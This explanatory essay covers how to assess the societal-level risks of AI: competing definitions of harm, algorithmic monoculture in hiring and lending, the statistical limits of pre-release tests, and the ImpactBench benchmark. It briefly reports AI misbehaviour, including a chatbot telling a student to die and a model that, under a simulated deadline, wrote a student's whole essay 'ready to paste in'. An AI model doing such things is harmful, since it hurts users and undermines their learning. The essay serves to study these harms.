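# Assessing the societal-level risks of AI systems, and the incentives for developers to do it

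## Harm to individuals, to groups and to society

Societal-level risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are risks to things that members of a society share, such as fair elections, reliable public information, equal access to work, or courts that people trust. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine injures a particular patient, who can notice the injury, complain and perhaps sue. If the same chatbot slowly shifts what a country believes about vaccines, over millions of conversations, hardly anyone can point to a loss of their own. Assessing societal-level risks means estimating how likely such damage is and how severe it would be. Much of the information needed is held by the companies that build AI systems, so the subject also includes what incentives would lead a company to look for harm that no customer reports.

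Researchers and legislators have not settled on a vocabulary. They speak of societal, systemic, structural and catastrophic risks, and the meanings of these terms overlap. Some laws now impose duties tied to one of these terms.

### Who builds, deploys and uses a model

Most of the worry is about general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies can build into their products. The organisation that trains such a model is its developer. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the trained model is not yet a product. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, distinguishes the model from the AI system around it. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Sometimes the developer builds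 the system itself, but often a software firm builds it and another organisation, the deployer, uses it in its own work.

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the developer is a "provider" and a firm that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider". Someone who talks to a chatbot at home is a user but not a "deployer", because the definition of that term excludes personal, non-professional activity.

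Developers and deployers have different information about an AI system. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that a model's capabilities arise in training and pass to every system built on it. No single application shows all of those capabilities. The deployer knows whom its system is used to judge, but the developer may never find out.

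### One hiring system, three kinds of harm

A company might use AI to screen job applications. In this example, a developer trained the model, a software firm built the screening tool on it, the company deploys the tool, and its recruiters use it. The applicants are not part of this chain and did not buy or choose the tool. But the tool might mark people down for career gaps, and so reject many women who took time off to raise children.

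*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021), an article on gaps in EU law, distinguishes three kinds of harm that an AI system can do. It defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interest. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, such as a qualified bookkeeper who loses an interview she should have had because a hiring tool rejects her. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the members of a group, who may be strangers to one another. If the tool rejects 3,000 of every 10,000 qualified applicants with a career gap and 2,000 of every 10,000 without one, the collective harm is the 1,000 extra lost chances per 10,000 qualified applicants with a gap. Societal harm is damage to an interest of society at large. People who never apply for the job, and even those who get it, have an interest in living in a society that gives its members equal access to work.

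Smuha's main example is a biased facial recognition system, but the same pattern occurs in less obvious cases. Targeted manipulation of voters damages an election even for people who were not targeted. Officials who rely on an opaque system to decide on benefits or sentences weaken the rule of law, even for people who never go to court.

Even if every citizen has an interest in equal access to work, societal harm is more than individual harm summed over more people, because that interest differs in kind from the interest each of the thousand women had in her own chance. The employer could settle the individual and collective harm by paying each woman for the chance she lost. Access to work would still be unequal for as long as the tool ran, and nobody can restore equal access to one citizen separately.

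The objection exposes a real gap, since the definition does not specify how much unequal treatment it takes to harm the common interest. One biased employer barely changes access to work. Smuha answers that societal harm typically comes from widespread or repeated use, and there is particular reason to expect this with general-purpose models because many employers' tools can rely on the same one. If ten employers used unrelated tools that each independently rejected 30% of qualified applicants like the bookkeeper, her chance of being rejected by all ten would be about six in a million. If all ten tools took the same verdict from the same model, her chance would be 30%. Real tools would fall somewhere between, but none of the ten employers could tell where from its own records.

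Smuha's definition also requires harm to be "wrongful", which is a separate problem. A firm that lawfully replaces its clerks with software wrongs nobody in particular, so a collapse in demand for clerks might not count as harm, however badly it affected a town. For assessing risk, it is better to drop the condition and ask only whether a common interest suffers, because otherwise the assessor has to decide who is to blame before measuring anything.

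### What societal harm is confused with

Societal harm is most often confused with a large number of individual harms, and some writers deliberately don't distinguish the two. In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of AI risks, Critch and Russell (2023) call harms "societal-scale" when they occur on the scale of an entire society, and include harms to individuals and groups once they are sufficiently widespread.

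When the US government moved identity checks for unemployment benefits to a service named ID.me, the software failed to recognise Bill Baine's face, and he went months without payments. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (Thomas and Bartolo, 2022) reports that the number of people receiving benefits fell by 40% in the three weeks after the change. Some of those who stopped receiving benefits were presumably fraudsters, but it is unclear how many were people like Baine. Thomas and Bartolo count the hours that the public spends on hold and the loss of trust in public services among the societal harms. Critch and Russell could accept both as societal. Under Smuha's definition, the hours are a collective harm, because they are the sum of what particular callers lose, while the loss of trust is societal, because it also affects people who have never claimed a benefit and may need to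 one day.

Catastrophic risk is defined by the size of the harm, and societal risk by damage to institutions such as elections, courts and markets. An industrial accident can kill hundreds of people without damaging those institutions, while a country can lose fair elections without anyone dying. The two categories overlap when a disaster is large enough to break the institutions too. Legislators have not agreed on which to regulate. California attaches duties to "catastrophic risk", which Schwab and colleagues report has no direct counterpart in the EU's rules.

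"Systemic risk" is the easiest of these terms to misread, because it has at least three meanings. In finance, where the term comes from, it means the risk that trouble in part of the financial system could disrupt financial services and seriously damage the rest of the economy. The EU AI Act uses it for a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with large effects on the EU market or on society that can spread at scale. The Act's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, gives examples as different as major accidents, harm to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) starts from the EU definition and sorts the risks described in 86 academic papers into 13 categories, without judging how plausible any of them is. The taxonomy could cover nuclear war and damage to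 the climate, as well as a biased hiring model in wide use, which could fall under large-scale discrimination.

Bengio and colleagues use the same term more narrowly. They divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which they define as risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy. The 2026 edition of their report covers only two topics under that last heading: effects on the labour market and effects on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. The headings sort risks by how they arise, so they give little indication of who is harmed. Manipulation of opinion appears under malicious use, though the main harm may be to an election. The 2026 edition is also narrower than the 2025 one and leaves bias, privacy and environmental effects to others, so the hiring tool has no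 obvious place in it.

Structural risk also concerns causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because the usual division into misuse and accidents covers only the last step before the harm, when a person abuses the technology or a system fails. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. On one disputed reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped to bring on the war, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. If changing one actor's behaviour would leave the danger about the same, the cause lies in the situation that all the actors share.

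Critch and Russell tell a fictional story about hiring. Employers use a freely available algorithm to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some begin to steal. The police use the same algorithm, which leads them to suspect the unemployed, and each arrest makes the next prediction worse. No single employer or police force could end the cycle by behaving better.

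The essay *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which draws on Zwetsloot's and Dafoe's work, treats structural risk as a way of looking at any risk, so it should not be a separate category beside misuse and accident. Before the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018, for example, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. The crash was an accident, but competitive pressure was a structural cause of it, so it makes little sense to ask what percentage of AI risk is "structural".

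### Two hard cases

Definitions that agree on elections can disagree on other cases. One hypothetical case is a chatbot that makes each of a hundred million users lonelier by one point on a hundred-point scale. Another is a single user who gets enough help from a model to carry out a biological attack.

| Definition | A hundred million users, each slightly lonelier | A biological attack by one user |
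|---|---|---|
| Societal harm (Smuha) | Collective; societal only if something shared suffers | Yes, for the damage to public safety |
| Societal-scale harm (Critch and Russell) | Yes, because it is so widespread | Yes, if the attack is large |
| Systemic risk (Bengio and colleagues) | Yes | No: malicious use |
| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Doubtful | Yes |
| Structural risk (Zwetsloot and Dafoe) | Largely | In part |

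The loneliness example is hypothetical, and the evidence for such an effect is mixed. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies that link heavy use of AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, with more loneliness, and others that find less loneliness or no measurable effect on social health. If the effect were real, no user would notice a one-point increase in loneliness, but the total would be the same as if two million people each became fifty points lonelier, assuming loneliness can be added up across people at all.

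Smuha counts even that total as collective harm. It becomes societal when it affects something that users and non-users share, which might happen in different ways. *Affective AI Safety* (2026), a paper on emotional harm, lists a "third-party level" between group and society, where AI changes relationships between people. For example, a user may stop calling a friend who has never used the app. Critch and Russell go further and compare the harm to lead in food. No single meal contains enough to notice, but mental health declines across a population, and institutions that depend on mentally healthy people can break down. This mechanism is plausible, but for chatbots it is still a conjecture.

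EU law could miss a companion app that keeps people at home. Its definition of systemic risk covers effects on public health, but the risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a companion app can have this effect with a much older model.

The attack lacks most of the features Smuha describes as typical of societal harm, such as slow onset and many contributors. The deaths are individual and collective harms, but the attack also damages everyone's interest in public safety, so it meets the definition of societal harm. The EU's recital explicitly lists biological risks, including that a model may lower the barriers to making a weapon. Bengio and colleagues classify the same event as malicious use, because one person causes it deliberately, and their chapter on systemic risks does not cover it.

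These labels help decide who should assess each harm. A model's ability to assist with a pathogen depends on what it learned in training, so the developer can test for it before release. Several developers did so in 2025, could not rule out that their new models would help novices, and added safeguards. Tests before release cannot show whether a hundred million people are becoming lonelier. That requires records of use over months, which the company running the chatbot holds, and a comparison with people who do not use it, which a public health agency is better placed to make. In the hiring case, an employer can check its own rejections, but only a party that sees many employers at once, such as the developer or a labour regulator, can find out whether they are all rejecting the same people.

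Harm without an identifiable victim is also easier to overlook. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk statements that the companies involved must file for investors in the United States. The type of risk was missing from the filings, both before and after the incident, for 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society. Allmendinger and colleagues' explanation is that harm to the public rarely gives any one person a legal claim. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the type of risk involved when, in 2024, its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when, in the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%. Such filings record what might cost a company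 money, so they are weak evidence of what it examines internally.

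## Why effects on society are harder to assess than harm to individuals

A company that seldom faces legal claims over harm to society has little reason to look for such harm, and would have trouble finding it if it did look. The argument that societal harm is harder to assess than individual harm rests on six premises. They are largely independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

### Tests miss small and rare effects

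Suppose a developer tests a chatbot on n people before release, and none of them has a psychotic episode. The risk per person, p, may still be above zero. The chance of seeing no episode among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ, and by convention statisticians rule out a value of p only if it makes that chance less than 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the largest value they cannot rule out is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which drug companies use to put an upper limit on the risk of side effects that did not appear in their trials. After a trial of 3,000 people without an episode, the true risk could still be 1 in 1,000.

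A study needs about 300,000 participants to rule out a risk of 1 in 100,000. Yet a chatbot with that risk and 500 million users would harm about 5,000 of them. User numbers on this scale are realistic, since Bengio and colleagues put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more at the start of 2026.

Even these figures are optimistic, because the rule of three assumes that the harm never happens without the chatbot. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 develops some condition every year anyway, and the chatbot adds 1 in 100,000. A randomised trial would then have to distinguish a rate of 101 cases per 100,000 people from a rate of 100. It would need about 160 million people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. Small effects on many people are also hard to detect. A chatbot that moved half a percentage point of voters from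 one candidate to the other could decide a close election, but a trial would need about 157,000 people per group to detect the shift.

The 5,000 is the highest number consistent with a trial of 300,000 people that found no cases. It is not a forecast, and the true number may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more frequent than they are.

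Releasing an AI system amounts to a much larger trial, which can reveal rare injuries but may miss slight changes in what a whole population believes. Drug companies discover rare side effects after approval, when doctors report them, and the same could work for psychotic episodes if doctors asked their patients about chatbots. But people don't see a doctor about a slight shift in their opinion of a candidate, so half a billion users may generate no reports of such shifts. That absence would be weak evidence that opinions hadn't changed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking of any result with zero cases how thoroughly the researchers looked, and for how long.

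### Effects combine across organisations

What happened to the bookkeeper when ten employers shared one hiring model can also happen in lending, where error rates may be much lower. If ten banks each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants and their errors are independent, all ten will reject only about one such applicant in ten trillion (0.05 to the tenth power). If they all rely on the same model, up to 5% of creditworthy applicants, or 50,000 in every million, cannot borrow from any of them. An audit of any one bank would find the same 5% error rate in both cases.

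Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make decisions worse overall, even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than the one each organisation would otherwise use. If two firms hire in turn from their own imperfect rankings, the second firm's ranking adds information that the first firm lacked, whereas with a shared ranking the second firm hires the runner-up from a list that contains the same mistakes. Each firm may still prefer the shared algorithm because it is the better choice for that firm alone. Cost also encourages sharing, since few organisations can afford to build their own system, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out.

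Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the reasoning behind the bank example into a general measure of what they call outcome homogenisation. They take the share of people whom every decision-maker fails, and divide it by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

H = P(all k fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here f₁ is the failure rate of the first decision-maker, and so on. If two banks each wrongly reject 5% of creditworthy applicants and their errors are independent, both should reject 0.25% of them. If both actually reject 2%, H is 8, and if their errors coincide completely, H is 20. In their experiments, systems trained on the same data were consistently more likely to fail the same people. Systems adapted from the same underlying model gave mixed results, depending on the adaptation method.

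Different models can still harm the same people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and the overlap was greater among more accurate models. In a simulated job market, 20 firms used a varied set of language models to rank real résumés, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview from any firm. Instead, about 20% received none, although some of them may have been weak applicants whom any sensible firm would turn down.

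Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate prejudice shared by AI models from shared good judgement. They asked ten models to choose between pairs of synthetic applicants, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten usually preferred the other applicant. The exclusion rate was 5.6% before post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and be useful, and 17.3% after it. Most of the increase came from closer agreement about qualifications, which is what an employer wants. But 20.1% of older applicants were excluded, compared with 14.5% of younger ones. Because the applicants were synthetic, these percentages may not carry over to real hiring.

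Raghavan has since criticised the worry about exclusion. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share a ranking, because a firm that loses its first choice to a competitor hires the next available person on its list. They concede that a shared algorithm excludes more people if every firm applies a fixed cut-off, as in the bank example, but object that such examples assume, without saying so, that there are more jobs or loans when algorithms differ.

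This is a strong reply for jobs. Hedden and Raghavan extend it to loans, where it is weaker because a bank that turns down a good borrower can buy government bonds instead. It fails for unemployment benefits, where everyone who is eligible should be paid and there is no fixed number of places. Monoculture can even help some applicants. In Kim and colleagues' simulations with one vacancy per firm, the people who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured could choose among many offers. So it remains open how much harm monoculture does. The premise still holds, because nobody could settle that question by testing one model or one employer.

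### Cause is hard to assign

To show that a technology harmed a society, an assessor needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. A drug trial estimates this by giving half the patients a placebo. An assessor studying chatbots in Germany has no equivalent country without chatbots to compare it with. Comparing Germany before and after chatbots doesn't solve the problem, because the country is also changing in other ways.

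Researchers have faced this problem for more than a decade with social media and teenage mental health. According to the *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), young people in North America and Western Europe are much less happy than they were 15 years ago, and social media use rose greatly over the same period. But in much of the rest of the world, social media is just as common and young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults'.

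*Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026), a chapter of that report, argues separately that social media is not reasonably safe for adolescents and that its rapid adoption in the early 2010s contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness that followed in many Western countries. Evidence about particular victims, such as teenagers whom criminals blackmailed with intimate pictures, can show that social media is unsafe without showing why a whole generation's mental health declined. The distinction between these two claims also matters for AI.

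Most of the statistical evidence compares individuals. *The effect of municipality-level social media use on youth mental health*, a Norwegian study, cites correlations of 0.05 to 0.17 between social media use and depression. Squaring these shows that less than 3% of the variation in depression goes along with social media use. Even that share could have other explanations. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents in which compulsive use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other, so depression may also increase use. Heavy users may also differ from light users in other ways. *Does Time on Social Media Predict Later Mental Health?* (Pedro, 2026) reports that Zetterqvist and colleagues followed more than 3,000 Swedish teenagers and found that time spent on social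 media at 15 did not independently predict anxiety or depression five years later.

A technology can have a large effect on society even if individuals' use of it correlates only weakly with harm. If smartphones changed the social life of an entire school, pupils without a social media account would suffer too, so comparing users with non-users would show little difference. Helliwell and colleagues present European survey data that give some evidence of such spillover. Internet use was associated with higher wellbeing where few of a person's peers used social media, and with lower wellbeing where many did. Experiments that pay volunteers to quit social media for a few weeks also miss this effect, because the volunteers' friends stay online.

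Natural experiments make it hard to maintain that social media had no effect at all. Facebook reached American colleges one after another, and broadband reached different areas of Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain at different times, so places still waiting can serve as a control group. *The consequences of abuse, neglect and cyber-bullying* concludes from such studies that the question of cause seems settled. But broadband also brought games, shopping and news, and Facebook in its college years was a different product from TikTok. Even a perfect estimate of Facebook's effect on campuses would not show how much of a national decline social media explains. Helliwell and colleagues conclude that heavy use is an important part of the explanation in some countries, alongside many other causes. For girls in Britain and Ireland, the gap in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak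 sense of belonging at school is four times the gap between light and heavy users of social media.

Expert reviews have not ended the dispute. Helliwell and colleagues include an analysis of three high-profile reports on the subject. The reports reached different conclusions and shared less than 1% of their sources.

Natural experiments will probably be scarcer for AI. When a chatbot launches in most countries on the same day, researchers have few countries with later launches to compare with the early ones. Even if they could measure the combined effect of all chatbots, they would still have to divide it among the companies. Suppose five similar chatbots together distort public debate. If one developer withdrew, its users would move to the other four and little would change, so each developer could truthfully say that the harm would have occurred without its product. By that measure, each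 company's contribution is close to zero, even though none of the harm would have occurred without the five chatbots. Researchers could instead divide responsibility by each company's share of use, but somebody would have to choose that rule, since it can't be derived from the data.

### Harm arrives late and may be hard to reverse

In the academic literature that Uuk and colleagues reviewed, systemic risks tend to build up gradually. One of the review's risk categories is change to social structures and relationships that may be impossible to undo. Social media again gives an idea of the timescale. Haidt and Rausch say adolescents adopted it in the early 2010s and mental illness rose in the middle of that decade. Australia raised the minimum age for ten platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025. If Haidt and Rausch are right, someone who was 13 when the rise in mental illness began was an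 adult well before the law changed.

Effects on society are harder to assess partly because the research is slow, and the product changes substantially during a study that lasts five years or more. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian study that tracked adolescents from 2014 to 2021, lists changes in the platforms among its limitations. AI developers replace their models far more often than social media platforms change, so a five-year study of a chatbot would probably report on a model that is no longer available.

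Changes are hard to reverse when people depend on each other's choices. In one study that Helliwell and colleagues summarise, people were happier after a month without Facebook but still wanted a significant sum to stay off it for another month. In another study, many young people wanted money to give up Instagram and TikTok on their own, but would have paid to have both removed from their whole community. A similar trap could develop at work. If law firms stopped hiring juniors because AI can draft contracts, the shortage of experienced lawyers would appear perhaps ten years later, and training replacements would take another ten. Labour-market evidence is needed to tell whether anything like this is happening.

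Acting before the evidence is in can also do harm. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules that come too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting can leave society exposed. Societies also adapt, and an assessor who treats every feared change as permanent could justify banning almost anything. These are good reasons not to act on every fear, but they don't make harms that appear late any easier to assess. An assessor can, however, estimate early how long a change would take to undo, even without knowing how harmful it will be. An employer can switch off a biased hiring tool in an afternoon, so waiting for evidence about it is less risky than waiting for evidence about a change that would deprive a profession of ten years of trainees.

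### Effects depend on uses that developers do not foresee

A model's effects on a society depend on more than its abilities. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes evaluating AI at three levels and uses misinformation as its example. Capability tests show how often a system gets facts wrong. Human interaction studies show whether people believe the errors, which may depend on who they are and how the product labels its output. Systemic effects, such as a loss of trust in shared media, depend on institutions outside the product, including fact-checkers and other sources that people consider authoritative. The same model might therefore do serious damage in one country and very little in another.

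General-purpose models make effects on society even harder to assess because users find new purposes for them. The models that Kim and colleagues used to rank résumés were general language models from companies such as Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, not hiring software. A recruiter only has to paste in the applications and ask for a ranking. If the developer has published the model itself, as with the ten that Bone and colleagues tested, recruiters can run it on their own computers, and the developer has no record of how they use it.

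Still, some uses of AI are easy to predict, such as people turning to chatbots for job applications, homework and company. Developers that run a model on their own servers can also see much of what customers do with it, and Weidinger and colleagues think that even complex interactions between a system and its surroundings are often within the developer's control. The possibility of unforeseen uses therefore doesn't justify failing to assess a model at all.

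A developer can't easily foresee how widely each use will spread, and a small difference in spread can make a large difference in harm. In the bank example, suppose that eight of the ten banks use the same model while the other two make independent errors. Of every million creditworthy applicants, all ten banks will reject about 125. If a ninth bank adopts the model, the number rises to 2,500, and if the tenth does too, it reaches 50,000. Even though the model itself hasn't changed, a forecast of adoption that is wrong by one bank makes the estimate of harm wrong by a factor of about 20.

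### People disagree about what counts as harm

Before anyone can measure a societal harm, someone has to decide what to measure and how much of it is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that evaluation is never neutral. For example, an assessor cannot count false claims without deciding which claims are false. Thomas and Bartolo describe unease about who should have the power to decide. Governments might use it to silence their opponents, but if governments stay out, the decision falls to companies that are mostly American and are not accountable to voters.

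People who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether an effect is good or bad. The post-training that Bone and colleagues studied gave qualifications more weight in models' choices between applicants. Qualifications explained 16.5% of the variation in those choices, up from 9.3%. The post-training also made the models less likely to pick older applicants. An employer could consider the product better while an older applicant considered it worse, without either of them misreading the data.

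Philosophers also disagree about what fairness requires. Hedden and Raghavan discuss John Broome's theory that people should get chances in proportion to the strength of their claims, so a slightly weaker candidate should sometimes win. They suggest that fairness may simply require giving the job to the strongest candidate. If Broome is right, a shared ranking that always puts someone second may be unfair to that person even when it is perfectly accurate, whereas on the other view there would be no unfairness to record.

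Harms and benefits are also hard to weigh against each other. The Wellbeing Research Centre (2026), which publishes the happiness report, found that young people who use social media for less than an hour a day have the highest wellbeing, higher than those who don't use it at all. In the survey that Helliwell and colleagues draw on, more of the heaviest users than light users had very low life satisfaction, but more were also completely satisfied, especially among boys. Even if social media caused all these differences, limiting heavy use could help the dissatisfied users and make the satisfied ones worse off. Someone who gives priority to the worst off would accept that tradeoff more readily than someone who adds up satisfaction across everyone.

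People may disagree mostly about borderline cases, since almost everyone agrees that rigged elections and depression in teenagers are bad. Harm to individuals also calls for value judgements, as when a court decides what a lost leg is worth. But courts have long experience of valuing injuries and hardly any of valuing a loss of public trust. People also cannot each choose their own level of societal risk. A patient can decide whether a drug's benefits are worth its risks to her, and her neighbour can decide otherwise, but the two of them share the same elections and much of the same news. An assessor could report the effects on each group separately and leave the weighing to elected politicians, which is good practice and would remove some of the difficulty.

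### Individual harm can also be hard to prove

One objection to the whole argument is that it compares societal harms that are hard to assess with easy individual ones, when many individual harms are also hard to prove. Bill Baine did not know for months why the ID.me software was failing him, until a journalist guessed that his internet connection might be at fault. Thomas and Bartolo make a similar point about air pollution, which may give someone asthma that they can't trace to a particular factory.

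For pollution, harm to a population can even be easier to establish than harm to any one person. Suppose that a district with a chemical plant has 1,250 new cases of asthma, while otherwise similar districts have 1,000. Researchers can attribute 250 cases to the plant with some confidence. But the chance that the plant caused any given patient's asthma is only one in five, so no patient could prove that it probably did. The collective harm is measurable because doctors diagnose asthma the same way everywhere and there are comparable districts without a plant.

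Some effects on society are easy to measure for similar reasons. Weidinger and colleagues list a model's energy use among the things a developer can test. Electricity has an agreed unit, a meter records its use immediately, and the consumption of two data centres can be added together. None of the first four premises applies to the meter reading, but they do apply to the electricity's effect on the climate or household bills, because that effect depends on which power stations would have run otherwise.

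The objection is therefore right that some societal harms are no harder to assess than some individual ones. But an effect is still hard to assess to the extent that the six premises hold for it. All six usually hold for changes in opinion, trust and access to work, whereas only one or two usually hold for a wrong dose of medicine.

### What more data would solve

More data would help most with rare effects. The limit of 3/n falls as n grows, and *Missing data as data* notes that a count of zero is much stronger evidence when it covers nearly the whole population. But the data have to record the harm, and a developer's conversation logs do not show who later lost a job or went into hospital. Effects that combine across organisations would also become visible if a regulator could pool the decisions of many employers or banks. Some of this work could use existing data, as Kim and colleagues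 did when they measured shared errors from test results that others had collected to rank individual models. Usage records would also reveal unforeseen uses, but only after release.

A larger sample of the same kind of data does little to establish cause. If unhappy teenagers turn to social media, a survey of ten million will contain the same misleading correlation as a survey of ten thousand, with a smaller margin of error. Data from trials, or from introducing a product in some places before others, would help. *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, a study of teenagers in Bradford, England, estimates that a three-hour daily limit could prevent up to 13 cases of serious anxiety and depression symptoms per school if the link is causal, and calls for trials to find out whether it is. Even a very large sample collected over one year cannot show a technology's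 effects over ten years. A legislature could use data to learn how many older applicants a hiring model shuts out and how much better the model's other choices are, but legislators would still have to decide whether to accept the trade-off.

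## Assessment before release: model tests, impact assessments and risk estimates

Developers have to decide whether to release a model without the usage records or long-term studies that could show its effects on society. Before release, they can test how the model behaves, document whom it might affect, or estimate how likely a particular harm is.

### Two schemes from 2023

Much of the current thinking about what such an assessment should cover comes from two schemes published in 2023. Weidinger and colleagues proposed one of them, which has three levels: an AI system's capabilities, its effects on users, and its effects on society. They also collected the evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound) available by October 2023. Most of these tested capabilities, and very few tested effects on society. Even popular topics had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of stereotyping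 and misrepresentation, 17% dealt with links between occupations and two genders, while religion, age and disability went largely untested.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023), written after workshops with about thirty experts, divides assessment differently. It separates what an assessor can examine in a "base system" from what an assessor can examine only among people. A base system is a model and its components before anyone has chosen a use for it. Its seven categories are: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, unequal performance, privacy, financial cost, environmental cost, and the labour of those who label data and moderate content. The five categories for people and society are trust and autonomy, inequality and violence, concentration of authority, labour and creativity, and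 the environment.

Each base category connects to at least one of the social ones. For example, an assessor can test before release whether a model works better in English than in other languages. If it does, people who speak other languages may start using English to get better answers, and those who don't know English may fall further behind. Detecting these effects requires evidence from the places where people use the model. Most of the methods that Solaiman and colleagues suggest for the social categories also require a released product. Examples include repeated surveys of trust across several countries and counts of the surveillance systems that governments have bought.

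Weidinger and colleagues suggest that assessors can get a first indication of effects on society without waiting, by using forecasts and experience with comparable technologies. Neither scheme includes a method for turning such indications into a measurement, and the test suites that followed have made the most progress on what a developer can observe in a conversation.

### Turning an expert's concern into a score

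A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Most AI benchmarks measure skills such as mathematics, but *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) tests how a model treats the person using it. The benchmark shows both how much a developer could learn before release and how many choices go into a score.

The process starts with a concern from a clinician, teacher or other expert, or with an existing benchmark. For example, a teacher may worry that students let a chatbot think for them. That concern is too vague to test, so a language model drafts specific behaviours an observer could recognise in a conversation, and the research team revises them. Each behaviour becomes a metric, labelled as desirable (such as asking a student guiding questions) or undesirable (such as doing the work without any teaching).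 A model passes a metric by showing the desirable behaviour or avoiding the undesirable one.

For every metric, another language model writes three situations, each in two versions, one with a teenage user and one with an adult. A second AI model then plays the user for up to six exchanges, with instructions to apply pressure at set moments, for example by mentioning a deadline or rejecting the first answer. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred, without seeing whether the metric counts it as good or bad. With 809 metrics, six versions per metric and ten models under test, this produced 48,540 conversations.

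The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Scores varied more between models on the second measure (29.8% to 68.4%) than on the first (59.2% to 75.1%). The models did worst in learning, where the rates were 45.9% and 16.3%. In one conversation, a simulated student under deadline pressure asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas but eventually wrote the whole essay, "ready to paste in". It later refused to invent citations.

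The reliability of these percentages depends on the judge model. A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and the judge model agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the raters' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.67, which is decent but well short of 1, the score for perfect agreement.

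The experts also often disagreed with one another. On four metrics that several of them rated, two experts gave the same verdict 44% to 73% of the time. They agreed least on whether a model had helped someone learn in steps, so an unclear standard may explain some of the poor result on learning. The experts considered the example conversations an adequate test of the metric in only 20 of 33 assessments. In one group of metrics, about models intruding on a user's planning, every model failed every test for undesirable behaviour, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring before attributing the failures to the models.

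Another reason for caution is that the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models tested, and came second. Claude Sonnet 5, which played the users, was also among the ten. A model might be lenient towards answers that resemble its own, so a model that wasn't being tested would have been a better judge.

The ranking also depends on how the scores are combined. Two of the 26 benchmarks, one on risks to children and one on harms from chatbots, supply 183 of the 349 metrics for undesirable behaviour. If every conversation counts equally, those two make up more than half of the score. If every benchmark counts equally, the order of the leading models changes:

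| Model | Undesirable behaviour avoided, each conversation weighted equally | Undesirable behaviour avoided, each benchmark weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

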